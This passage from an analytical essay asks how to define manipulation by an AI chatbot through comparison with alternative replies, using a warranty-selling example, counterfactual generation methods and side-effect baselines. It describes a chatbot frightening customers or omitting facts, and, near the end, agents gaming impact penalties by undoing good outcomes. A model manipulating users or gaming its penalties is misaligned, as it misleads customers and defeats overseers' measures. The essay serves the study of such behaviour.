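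Free text would also have a convenient structure if users were perfectly rational, a case economists study as Bayesian persuasion. A sender commits publicly to a rule for what it will say in each situation, and the receiver, who knows the rule, updates her beliefs correctly. The sender then never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. For the warranty this means two messages, "buy" and "don't buy", in place of 10²⁵⁰. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* that the classic solutions break down with natural language, and they make the problem manageable by letting the sender choose among short prompts for a language model instead of among whole texts. The reduction to two messages is of little use for defining manipulation, because it assumes that alarming wording cannot alarm the customer.

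### Some, every and on average

A definition that compares a reply with all the alternatives must specify how to combine the comparisons. It could require that some alternative would have changed the person's choice, that every alternative would have, or that the reply differs from the average alternative. Each of these tests can be reasonable for a small set of sensible options, but none works for unrestricted text.

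Nearly every reply meets the condition "some alternative would have changed the choice", because the alternatives include every string, even lies, threats and insults. For almost anyone who is still undecided, one of those strings would change the choice. A customer who bought a warranty after reading the plain facts would probably have declined if the chatbot had told her, falsely, that the insurer had gone bankrupt, so the plain facts meet the condition. The exceptions are replies to people whose minds no text could change.

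The condition "every alternative would have changed the choice" fails for the opposite reason. The alternatives include near-copies of the actual reply, such as one that replaces "repair" with "fix". A near-copy almost always leads to the same choice, which makes the condition false. The condition therefore classifies a plain statement of the facts as non-manipulative, but it does the same for even the most frightening sales pitch.

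An average avoids both extremes, but it needs a weight for each alternative. If the weights are equal, the measure in effect compares each reply with a malfunction, because nearly all of the 10²⁵⁰ strings are random sequences of tokens. That isn't a useful baseline. Suppose that 33% of customers would buy the warranty after the chatbot produced gibberish, slightly fewer than the 35% who buy with no advice. The frightening reply without the facts, at 50%, is then 17 percentage points above the average, and the plain facts, at 15%, are 18 points below it. If the measure ignores direction, honest information scores as slightly more manipulative than fear.

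Removing the gibberish does not make equal weights safe, because one message can have many wordings. The five replies in the warranty table have an average purchase probability of 0.39, so the frightening reply without the facts scores 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. Now add nine paraphrases of one of the five replies, each with the same effect as the original:

| Alternatives | Average chance of a purchase | Score of the frightening reply |
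|---|---|---|
| The five replies | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| With nine more versions of the plain facts | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| With nine more versions of the sales reply | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The reply and its effect on customers are the same in all three rows.

Voting theorists know this problem from elections, where adding a near-duplicate of a candidate can change the winner under some voting rules. Rules that avoid this are called independent of clones. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that a standard way of training language models on human preferences lacks a version of this property. Adding an answer that differs from an existing one by a single synonym can noticeably change what the method learns. They fix this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. Similar weighting could repair the average here, but someone would first have to decide which replies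 resemble each other. Counting shared words would not be enough, because it would treat "will break" and "will not break" as near-duplicates.

Linguists met a related difficulty in explaining how people understand what a speaker leaves unsaid. Someone who hears "some of the students passed" usually concludes that not all of them did, because the speaker could have said "all". But the speaker could also have said "some but not all", so by the same reasoning the hearer should conclude that everyone passed. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* that the full set of utterances is too large for a listener to reason over and also produces contradictions like this one. Linguists therefore restrict the alternatives or weight them by how much a listener would expect them. The full set also gives contradictory results for the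 warranty, because the plain facts push customers towards buying when compared with the lie about the bankrupt insurer, but away from buying when compared with the frightening reply.

### The best alternative depends on how long one searches

Comparing the reply with the best alternative, meaning the one that would have done most to prevent a bad outcome, gives a result that depends on how many replies an auditor samples. If the bad outcome is the purchase of an overpriced warranty, the best alternative is the reply with the lowest purchase probability. Nobody can search all 10²⁵⁰ strings for that reply, so in practice the auditor would sample some and use the best one found.

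Suppose the effects of the sampled replies follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of ten samples is then on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred 2.51, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For larger samples, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 · ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 3.24 for a thousand.

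To see how this affects a score, suppose purchase probabilities among the sampled replies have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the chatbot gave an average reply, at 0.35.

| Replies sampled | Best one found, in standard deviations | Its purchase probability | Score of the average reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

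Suppose a regulator set the threshold for manipulation at 0.10. An auditor who sampled ten alternatives would find the reply acceptable, and one who sampled a hundred would find it manipulative, even though they agreed on what the chatbot wrote and what the customer did.

On a true bell curve, the score never stops rising, though it rises more and more slowly. Ten billion samples give 6.45 standard deviations, or a purchase probability of about 0.03, and a still longer search would soon predict an impossible negative probability. Real purchase probabilities have a floor, and a long enough search would get close to it. But the reply at the floor is whatever text is most effective at stopping people from buying, quite possibly a well-made lie, so a chatbot would look manipulative because it did not lie to its customers for their own good.

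Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that search effort matters with real people. In some conditions, the model generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points in open-source models. In models that commercial developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that those models' replies vary less, so there is less to choose from. An auditor's result would therefore depend on how much the sampled replies vary as well as on how many there are.

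### Blame, and what an alternative would have cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a best alternative of this kind, though they define blame and not manipulation. For an action *a*, an alternative *a*′ and an outcome φ, they first measure how much more likely *a* made the outcome:

δ = max(0, P(φ | *a*) − P(φ | *a*′))

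They then reduce this number if the alternative would have cost the agent more. With *c* for the cost of an action, the degree of blameworthiness relative to *a*′ is

δ · (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

The overall degree of blameworthiness is the largest value this expression takes for any alternative. The number *N* must be larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger *N* makes cost count for less. The discount for cost covers cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction made Tom's death certain when it was avoidable, so δ is 1, but few people would blame him.

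Let φ be the purchase of the warranty, and set all costs to zero for now. If the five replies in the table are the only options, the best alternative is the plain facts. The frightening reply without the facts has a blameworthiness of 0.35, and giving no advice has 0.20. These results are defensible, since a chatbot that gives no advice withholds something useful. But suppose we add the lie about the bankrupt insurer, which has a purchase probability of 0.02. The blameworthiness of giving no advice then rises to 0.33, and that of the plain facts rises from zero to 0.13.

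Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count time and cognitive effort as costs, so the effort of finding a better reply could naturally count too. This might rescue the definition if it limited the search. Suppose each sampled reply costs one unit, and take the scores of 0.08, 0.13 and 0.16 from the search above. With *N*, which sets the size of the discount, at 2,000, the score from a thousand samples is halved, and the highest of the three discounted scores is about 0.12, from a hundred samples. The score no longer keeps growing with effort, which is an improvement. With *N* = 10,000, however, the thousand-sample search has the highest score, about 0.15, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective.

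A worse problem is that *N* depends on which actions are in the set, because it must exceed the cost of every available action. If the set contains all 10²⁵⁰ strings, finding a particular one by blind sampling would take roughly 10²⁵⁰ attempts, and *N* has to be larger still. The cost of a thousand samples is negligible relative to such an *N*, so the discount disappears for every search anyone could carry out, and the cost term can't limit the search unless someone has already limited the set.

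Basing costs on something other than effort also has drawbacks. A modeller could assign lies a high cost, which would remove the lie about the bankrupt insurer but leave every reply that frightens or reassures people with true statements. The modeller has some choice over which consequences count as costs. If the shop's lost profit counts, honesty gets a high cost for exactly the sellers who gain most from pressure. With *N* = 100 and a cost of 40 for giving the plain facts, the blameworthiness of the frightening reply falls from 0.35 to 0.21.

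Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner stop comparing an action with every alternative when the outcome is good. Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom lives. Since Bob could have shot Tom, the formula makes him fully responsible for Tom's survival, and it would be strange to praise him for that. For praise, they therefore compare the action with a single default, usually doing nothing or doing what people expect. For intention, they allow a restricted reference set, partly because the set of possible acts can be large. Ward and colleagues adopted this idea. The case of the bankrupt insurer should be treated like the shooting, because in both cases a terrible option that nobody was considering determines the result.

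### Counting only what the system might have said

One could object that most of the 10²⁵⁰ strings were never real possibilities. A chatbot in a laptop shop was not going to produce gibberish or invent a bankruptcy, so a fair comparison would include only what it might actually have written.

Counting only plausible replies leaves far fewer alternatives. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how many plausible next tokens a model effectively has at each step, which they call the branching factor. If the branching factor is *B*, a text of *N* tokens has about as much uncertainty as a choice among *Bᴺ* equally likely texts. They found that alignment tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. If those opening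 values held throughout a 50-token reply, the effective number of replies would be about 10⁵⁴ before tuning and about 9,100 after it.

The model's own probabilities also supply the missing weights for an average. Gibberish gets almost no weight, and paraphrases are no longer a problem, because ten wordings of the plain facts share the probability the model gives to stating them.

But the system's own habits then become the standard for judging it. Suppose one chatbot gives the frightening reply 95% of the time and the plain facts 5% of the time. Its average purchase probability is 0.48, so the frightening reply scores only 0.02. A chatbot with the opposite proportions has an average of 0.17, so the same reply scores 0.33. The more often a system frightens its customers, the lower each frightening reply scores. If the score is the reply's purchase probability minus the average, a system's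 scores average exactly zero over its own replies, so the test could never show that a policy as a whole is manipulative.

The phrase "might have written" is also imprecise. Without further restrictions, a language model gives every string some probability. Operators usually exclude unlikely tokens at each step, and Yang and colleagues kept only the most likely ones, which together held 90% of the probability. Whether a particular reply was possible can therefore depend on whether someone chose 90% or 95%. It depends even more on the operator's instructions. The shop's chatbot might never state the repair rate under its present instructions and always state it under slightly different ones.

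Moral philosophers have a similar long-running dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates it with Professor Procrastinate, whom a graduate student asks for comments on a paper. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor declines, the student will find weaker help and get a second-rate job. But if the professor agrees, the professor would never actually write the comments, and the student would get no job. Actualists hold that the professor should decline because of what would really happen, while possibilists hold that the professor should agree because the professor could write the comments.

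Critics of actualism complain that it lets people escape obligations through their own faults. Timmerman and Cohen also describe intermediate positions and consider the dispute unresolved. The complaint applies to a chatbot even if it has no obligations. Comparing its utterance only with what it would have said instead excuses it because of how its developer trained it, and the training is often what one wants to assess. Including everything it could have said means comparing the utterance with all 10²⁵⁰ strings again.

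The alternatives don't have to come from the system under review, though. In some recent models of how people interpret language, such as those in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (2026), a separate language model generates what a speaker would normally say in a given situation, without being given the actual utterance. For the warranty, it would generate things a shop assistant might ordinarily tell a customer who asks about repairs. The shop could not remove the plain facts from that set by training its own chatbot to leave them out.

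## Generating alternative utterances and grouping them by meaning

Since nobody can list every reply a chatbot might give, several researchers use a language model to generate a few alternatives. These leave out most possible lies and all nonsensical replies. Unlike a catalogue of actions, a generated list also doesn't show which actions are distinct. Ten replies may all give the same message in different words, so someone has to group them by meaning.

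### Rerunning the model with the same noise

One way to generate an alternative utterance is to ask what the same system would have written in slightly different circumstances. In the laptop shop, an auditor could ask what the chatbot would have told this customer if the operator had not instructed it to sell warranties.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, and Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, developed a method for such questions at about the same time. Both teams split the writing of a token into a fixed part and a random part. The model computes a score λ for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The sampler adds a random number *U* to each score and writes the token with the highest total:

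token = argmax*ᵥ* (λ*ᵥ* + *Uᵥ*)

In the Gumbel-max model of sampling, the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to describe maxima. Each token is then chosen with exactly the probability the language model assigns it.

Given a finished text, the method then infers which random numbers could have produced it, draws one set of them and holds it fixed. It changes the prompt or the model's parameters, recomputes the scores and adds the same random numbers to produce a second text. Any difference between the two texts should come from the change, not from chance.

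Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the result with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The model gives A a probability of 0.6, and the sampler writes A. If a new prompt raises A's probability to 0.7, the method always writes A again, although a fresh sample would produce B 30% of the time. If the new prompt instead lowers A's probability to 0.3, the method writes A half the time, compared with 30% for a fresh sample. This is because, with two tokens, sampling works like drawing a number between 0 and 1 and writing A if it falls below A's probability. The first draw must have been below 0.6, so there is a 50% chance that it was also below 0.3.

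Pona and colleagues think the method's main weakness is that having seen a token always raises its probability in the new context, whatever the token means there.

In longer texts, the method can also lose the original meaning. Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, an old, small model, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. In one original text, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, but in the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. The edit also changed continuations of Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the Louvre, with a normalised edit distance of 10–15% between original and counterfactual. The researchers explain that small differences in token choice build up because each token depends on all the earlier ones. An auditor who removed the sales instruction might therefore get a reply whose facts, length and advice all differ from the original,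 with no way to tell which differences matter.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends this approach to agents that act in an environment, and examines what an agent would have done and reported if the user had worded the request differently.

### Holding the meaning fixed instead

Pona and colleagues introduce their alternative, abstract counterfactuals, with a text adventure. A player meets a bear in the woods and can face it (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). A language model chooses option 2. We then ask what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 means facing the lion. The token-level method makes option 2 more likely because the model wrote "2" before. But the model was cautious with the bear, so a sensible prediction would give a higher probability to a cautious choice with the lion.

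Their solution is an abstraction, which maps each action to a class of meaning, here "cautious" or "courageous". The mapping takes the situation into account, so the same token can belong to different classes in different scenes. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the random factors behind the class of the observed action, ignoring which token expressed it.
2. Apply those factors to the new situation, which gives a probability for each class there.
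3. Turn the classes back into actions. Within a class, each action keeps the relative probability that the model gives it in the new situation.

For an action *a*′, a class *y*′ and a new situation *s*′, the third step uses Bayes' rule:

P(*a*′ | *y*′, *s*′) = P(*y*′ | *s*′, *a*′) · P(*a*′ | *s*′) / P(*y*′ | *s*′)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and that only option 2, facing the lion, is courageous. Suppose the second step gives caution a probability of 0.8. Options 1 and 3 share that 0.8 in their original ratio of 3 to 2, so they get 0.48 and 0.32. The probability of facing the lion falls from 0.5 to 0.2, whereas the token-level method would have raised it.

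Pona and colleagues first applied this to MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with annotations marking the ethical features of each scene. In one scene, the model chose option 0, which led to physical harm. In another scene, the abstract method raised the probability of the harmful options, while the token-level method raised the probability of whichever option was labelled 0. The second scene also had an extra option with no corresponding random number from the original choice, so the researchers had to fill in a zero. They present these cases only as illustrations.

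They measured performance on two free-text tasks. In one, which used the Bios dataset of short biographies, they altered GPT2-XL's internal representations to turn text about men into text about women, and checked whether the person kept the same profession. In the other, they changed the last token of a prompt taken from GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral", and checked whether the continuation expressed the same emotion. They ran each test with classes from the dataset and again with classes that another language model devised. The table shows how often the most likely class changed.

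| Test | Classes | Abstract method | Token-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bios, GPT2-XL | Professions | 4% | 40% |
| Bios, GPT2-XL | Devised by a model | 12% | 38% |
| GoEmotions, GPT2-XL | Emotions | 2% | 32% |
| GoEmotions, GPT2-XL | Devised by a model | 27% | 54% |
| GoEmotions, Llama-3.2-1B | Emotions | 5% | 37% |
| GoEmotions, Llama-3.2-1B | Devised by a model | 41% | 67% |

In one biography, a journalist became a lawyer under the token-level method and remained a journalist under the abstract one.

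The large differences are less surprising than they look, because the abstract method selects texts by class and the same classifier then judges whether the class stayed the same. For emotions, that classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, where 1 would mean no errors. A separate measure of similarity gives more independent support. In 72–82% of cases, the abstract method's outputs for a given starting point resembled each other more than the token-level outputs did, though texts from a single class would tend to be similar anyway.

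Pona and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many samples from the model, which takes computing time, and that someone has to define the abstraction, which can be difficult. But the method needs no access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor could use it on a commercial chatbot.

An auditor would also have to adapt the method to a different purpose. Pona and colleagues want to know what an agent would do in another situation, given what it did in the observed one, so they favour actions of the same class. If the observed reply belongs to the class "frightens the customer", their procedure mostly generates other replies that frighten the customer, but a test for manipulation needs replies from other classes. The auditor could still use the sorting and the third step, by sampling a few hundred replies to the customer's question, sorting them into classes and drawing an alternative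 from each.

### Should the original reply influence the alternative?

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, disputes the need to recover any random numbers. To find out what a model might have written in response to another prompt, one can simply run it on that prompt. Beckers calls this the simple semantics. For an original prompt *x* with output *y*, and a different prompt *x*\*, it states that

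P\*(*y*\* | *y*, *x*, *x*\*) = P(*y*\* | *x*\*)

so the original output has no influence on the counterfactual one. Beckers proves that this follows if the sampling is truly random.

One could object that computers only imitate randomness, so there is a fact about which numbers the sampler used. Beckers replies that taking this literally has odd consequences. If the program sets its random numbers by the clock, adding "and on Wednesday instead of Tuesday" to the question "what would it have said to the other prompt?" could completely change the answer. The Gumbel method doesn't describe the real sampler, because it replaces it with one chosen for its convenient properties.

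The most important of these properties is counterfactual stability, which allows a different output to replace the original only if the new prompt raised its probability by a larger factor than it raised the original's. Beckers considers a model that ignores its prompt and picks a number from 1 to 1,000 at random. If it picked 1, stability implies that it would certainly have picked 1 under any other prompt, whereas the simple semantics gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000. The Gumbel model also has effects beyond stability. In another of Beckers's examples, a fresh sample would produce two possible outputs with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, and the Gumbel model changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, although the original output gives no reason for the change.

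Beckers therefore treats stability as an optional bias towards outputs close to the original. It helps with some tasks, such as comparing several models with fewer samples, but makes it harder to find outputs that differ substantially. Anyone who wants this bias can add it explicitly with a selection function, a rule for which outputs to consider.

The choice affects the score of a single reply. In the warranty example, suppose the chatbot has only two possible replies. If it frightens the customer without giving the facts, 50% buy, and if it states the plain facts, 15% buy. It frightens 60% of customers with the sales instruction and 30% without it. These probabilities are the same as for token A above, so the same calculation applies if the two replies behave like two tokens. The score is the reply's purchase probability minus the expected purchase probability of its alternative.

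| Method | Chance that the alternative to a frightening reply also frightens | Score of the frightening reply | Score of the plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Fresh sample | 0.3 | 0.245 | −0.105 |

With a threshold of 0.20, the frightening reply would be manipulative under one method and acceptable under the other. But the chatbot's average score over all its replies is 0.105 under both methods (0.6 × 0.175, or 0.6 × 0.245 − 0.4 × 0.105). The averages match because averaging the counterfactuals over all the possible noise gives the same result as sampling afresh. The choice of method therefore affects how we judge single utterances but not how we judge a policy.

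Fresh sampling seems better for single utterances. The random numbers contain no information about the customer or the warranty, and holding them fixed makes the alternative more likely to repeat the reply under investigation, which hides part of that reply's effect.

### Alternatives by grammar

Linguists have worked on a narrower version of this problem for decades. For "some of the students passed", they need a set of alternatives that includes "all" but excludes "some but not all". *Structurally-defined alternatives* (Katzir 2007) derives such a set from the sentence's grammatical structure. According to Linglib's page on the theory, *Structurally-Defined Alternatives*, a speaker's alternatives are the sentences that can be made from the original by deleting, contracting or substituting parts. For example, substitution turns "some student sleeps" into "every student sleeps" (Linglib,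 *Katzir 2007*). "Some but not every student sleeps" isn't an alternative, because it requires adding material.

Using grammar to determine which alternatives count is attractive for a definition of manipulation because it doesn't require a view about honesty or pressure. Fox and Katzir (2011), in *On the characterization of alternatives*, argue that conversational context could not determine the alternatives, because it cannot separate two that mirror each other, as "all" and "some but not all" do.

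However, Katzir's rule works badly for the warranty example. Suppose the chatbot writes, "A breakdown could ruin you." The most relevant alternative is a reply that adds the 5% failure rate and the 300-euro cost of a repair. The rule normally excludes this reply because it needs extra clauses, just as it excludes "some but not every". A definition based on the rule would therefore tend to miss manipulation by omission.

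The rule also allows falsehoods, since substitution turns "a 5% chance" into "a 50% chance" as easily as "some" into "every". It doesn't keep the set small either. If each word in a 50-word reply had only five possible substitutes, there would be 6⁵⁰, or about 10³⁹, alternatives before counting deletions.

Linguists disagree about the rule even for the sentences it was meant to explain. In *Structurally Defined Alternatives and Lexicalizations of XOR*, Swanson gives three examples in which structural complexity makes no difference to what a hearer infers, and doubts that any single factor explains all such inferences. *Conceptual alternatives* builds on Katzir's theory but proposes that people compare the concepts behind sentences as well as the sentences themselves. Comparing concepts is closer to what a definition of manipulation needs, because a frightening claim and a reassuring one can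 have the same grammar.

### Language models as proposers and judges

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) uses language models to generate the alternatives that linguists usually write by hand. In its framework, SAGE, "proposers" generate alternatives, "evaluators" judge them, and fixed rules combine the results. Separating the two jobs is useful here because it shows which one a language model does well.

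In the second case study, a listener hears "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" and must infer that the killing was somehow unusual, since the speaker could have said "killed". The proposer generates three ordinary descriptions of each possible event. One evaluator compares their complexity with the original sentence's, and another judges which event is more typical. The combined model found the intended meaning of such roundabout sentences about 80% of the time, while the same language model answering directly almost always chose the ordinary meaning.

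The proposals compared well with human writing. Thirty-four people rated how natural each sentence was as a description of the event, on a 100-point scale. They rated the generated sentences about as highly as sentences the researchers had written for that event, and about 24 points higher than sentences written for the other event. In the third case study, which covers a wider range of hints and evasions, 108 people rated explanations of what a speaker meant. The generated explanations scored 2.6 points below the researchers' own, a difference that could be due to chance.

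The evaluators' results depended on what they had to judge:

| Judgement | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of two events is more typical | Correct in 92.5% of 62 cases |
| Whether a sentence is literally true of a described scene | 82% correct on the test sentences |
| Whether a speaker has broken a rule of conversation | Almost always answered yes |

The rules in the last row come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people expect each other to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. The evaluator found violations in more than 90% of ordinary, direct answers. People who judged the same material usually found none.

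Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that models do better on judgements that people find intuitive than on theoretical ones. Another reason is that proposing leaves more room for error than evaluating. Any natural sentence is a good proposal, and a bad one does little harm if a later step removes it. In the first case study, where the task was to describe simple coloured shapes, the proposer sometimes added details that weren't there, such as a small dent in a wall. An accurate evaluator would have rejected the sentence about the dent. An evaluator has only one right answer to find, and no later step corrects its mistakes.

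Of the raters, 29.5% of those who rated sentences and 83% of those who rated explanations failed a check on whether they were following instructions. Removing them did not change the overall pattern, but it left only about 18 people who rated explanations. The evaluator scores also come largely from GPT-3.5, a 2023 model. Current models reason far better and would probably score well above 82% on literal truth.

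Better models may not help as much with judging whether a reply follows the rules of conversation. Human raters gave similar answers for replies designed to break different rules, so it is unclear which answers a better evaluator should match. Judging whether a reply puts unfair pressure on the customer is more like this task than like checking whether a wall is green.

*COUNTERMEM* (2026) shows how much easier the problem is when a tool outside the language model can check the alternatives. When an agent's attempt at a task fails, the system generates at most four edited versions of the failed step and runs each one through a software test, a proof checker or a similar tool. Some of the edits can be bad because the tool filters them out. An auditor can check part of a warranty reply this way, such as whether it states the correct failure rate, but no program can certify that a reply isn't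 manipulative.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also noticed that their proposers often produced several wordings of the same alternative. They consider this realistic, since people can express a message in many ways. These near-duplicates are a problem for a definition that averages over alternatives, and they are the main reason to group the replies.

### How coarse the groups should be

Grouping solves the problem of near-duplicates if the groups are right. If the plain facts and their nine paraphrases count as one action, the frightening reply's score stays at 0.11 instead of rising to 0.26.

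An auditor also has to decide which replies count as one action. Suppose they group replies only by whether they recommend the warranty. Three of the replies that do have purchase probabilities of 0.50 (fear without the facts), 0.40 (fear with the facts) and 0.55 (the sales reply). The same group would include an honest recommendation: "On average it costs more than it saves, but if you couldn't find 300 euros at short notice, I'd take it." If the purchase probability after that reply is 0.30, the group averages about 0.44. The two replies that don't recommend the warranty, no advice and the plain facts, average 0.25.

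The abstraction treats every recommendation as the same action, so they all score 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19. If each were compared separately with the other group, the honest recommendation would score 0.05 and the sales reply 0.30. Grouping them removes the difference that the definition was supposed to find. It also only partly solves the problem of near-duplicates, because nine more versions of the honest recommendation would lower the group's average to 0.34 and halve the sales reply's score.

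The obvious remedy is to use finer groups. The auditor could record whether a reply recommends the warranty, advises against it or does neither, whether it states the failure rate, whether it states the repair cost, and whether it compares the price with the expected saving. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 groups, and puts the honest recommendation in a different group from the frightening reply that leaves out the facts. To separate a calm statement of the facts from a frightening one, the auditor also has to record tone, and using the 28 categories from GoEmotions raises the number of groups to 672.

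Each group needs its own purchase probability. Estimating it experimentally to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to about 385 people per group. Two groups would need fewer than 800 people, 24 groups about 9,000 and 672 groups about 260,000. Thirty yes-or-no features would create more than a billion groups, so the auditor would again face a nearly endless list.

Pona and colleagues say that an abstraction should be neither too coarse nor too fine, and leave the balance to expert judgement or to an automatic method for finding concepts. This is reasonable for predicting an agent's behaviour, where one can check whether the predictions are useful. In a definition of manipulation, however, the expert may already rely on a view of what counts as manipulation when grouping replies. One of the MACHIAVELLI labels that Pona and colleagues use as an abstraction is "manipulation".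 That causes no difficulty in their work, but a definition of manipulation would be circular if it sorted replies into manipulative and non-manipulative ones before comparing them.

Can anyone choose the groups without such a judgement? Three candidates look neutral.

An auditor could let a language model find the groups. Pona and colleagues gave a model a set of sampled texts and asked for categories that divide them "at the semantic level". That wording steers the model towards meaning over tone. The categories also depend on the sample, so if a chatbot frightens nearly everyone, the model may sort the texts by kind of fear.

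A stricter criterion puts two texts in the same group if each logically implies the other. Pona and colleagues considered a method of this kind but didn't use it because it suits specific claims better than longer text. The criterion can be applied without judging what counts as manipulation, but it groups "5% of these laptops need a repair" with "95% never need one". The choice of comparison then depends on which kind of influence one is looking for, because comparing groups would miss any effect of that difference in framing, while comparing replies within a group would detect only that effect.

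The third possibility is to group replies by their effect, so that two replies with the same purchase probability count as the same action. This requires no labels, but it treats a sound argument that persuades 40% of customers as the same action as a scare tactic that persuades 40%.

So every abstraction involves deciding which differences the definition can detect, which is a weaker commitment than deciding which differences are manipulative. A seller and a consumer advocate could apply the label "states the failure rate" in the same way while disagreeing about whether leaving the rate out is wrong. An auditor can also calculate the score under several groupings. If a reply scores high under all of them, the choice of groups matters little, and if its score depends on one label, the disagreement is at least about that label.

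This grouping cannot detect a technique that nobody thought to label. Suppose the chatbot states all the facts calmly and recommends nothing, but also mentions a 200-euro "platinum" warranty that adds almost no cover, so that the 90-euro one looks moderate. Even with 672 groups, that reply falls in the same group as replies that state only the plain facts. The extra sales would raise the group's average slightly, and every reply in the group, including the honest ones, would get the same score.

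## Which utterance should count as the reference

Generating and grouping a few alternatives gives an auditor a short list, but doesn't settle which one to use as the reference. In the warranty example, 50% of customers buy after the frightening reply that omits the facts. That reply scores +0.15 against no advice (0.50 − 0.35), +0.35 against the plain facts (0.50 − 0.15) and −0.05 against the typical sales reply (0.50 − 0.55). With a threshold of 0.10, it counts as manipulative compared with no advice or the plain facts, but not compared with the typical sales reply, which leads to slightly more purchases.

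### What a reference has to do

A useful reference has to meet four conditions:

- People's reaction to it must be definite enough to estimate. "An ordinary answer" is too vague to put into a response model.
- Its influence must be acceptable, because any reply with the same effect gets a score of zero.
- It must not depend on the system under review. Otherwise a developer could lower the system's scores by retraining it.
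- An auditor must be able to identify it without already knowing which replies are manipulative. Otherwise the definition is circular.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, similarly require that the "default action" in their training method not depend on what the system does or on its current policy.

Many of the candidates come from research on side effects, the unwanted changes a system makes while doing its task, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts from the system's reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. The paper compares three baselines, which carry over to a chatbot as follows.

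| Baseline | For a robot | For the warranty chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the robot started | The customer's views before the conversation |
| Inaction | The world if the robot had never acted | Her views if the chatbot had never replied |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the robot had skipped only its last action | Her views if the chatbot had left out only its latest message |

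*Low impact agency* (2023) calls the choice among such worlds "the baseline problem" and warns that it is more complicated than it seems.

### Saying nothing

Silence is the obvious candidate because it is available in every conversation, nobody has to write it, and any difference from it seems to be caused by the chatbot. The three baselines are all meant to capture this idea, but for each one Krakovna and colleagues found a case where it fails.

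To test the starting state as a baseline, they simulated a small restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored, so under two of the three penalties they tested, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt. A chatbot with this baseline would have a similar reason to keep a customer from reading an independent test report, because the report would change her mind.

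The inaction baseline solves this, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another simulation, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. Under several penalties, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A chatbot could do something similar with a customer who believes that 40% of laptops break. If it tells her the true rate, her belief differs from what it would have been without the chatbot. The chatbot could reduce its penalty by adding, "But of course, you never know," to pull her belief back toward 40%.

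The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo good work, but it can fail to penalise damage when doing nothing would be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car goes unpenalised, because the crash would have spilled it too. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but admit that such a baseline is hard to define for every task. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) adds that the stepwise baseline may favour inaction when safety requires the agent to act. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also notes that inaction is not always safe.

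Left alone, the laptop customer overestimates the risk of a breakdown, and 35% of customers like her buy an overpriced warranty. Against that baseline, the plain facts score 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20, which is larger in magnitude than the frightening reply's +0.15. A measure that ignores direction would therefore rate the honest answer as more manipulative. A measure that counts only pushes towards buying avoids this, but it gives a score of zero to a chatbot that notices the customer's mistake and doesn't correct it.

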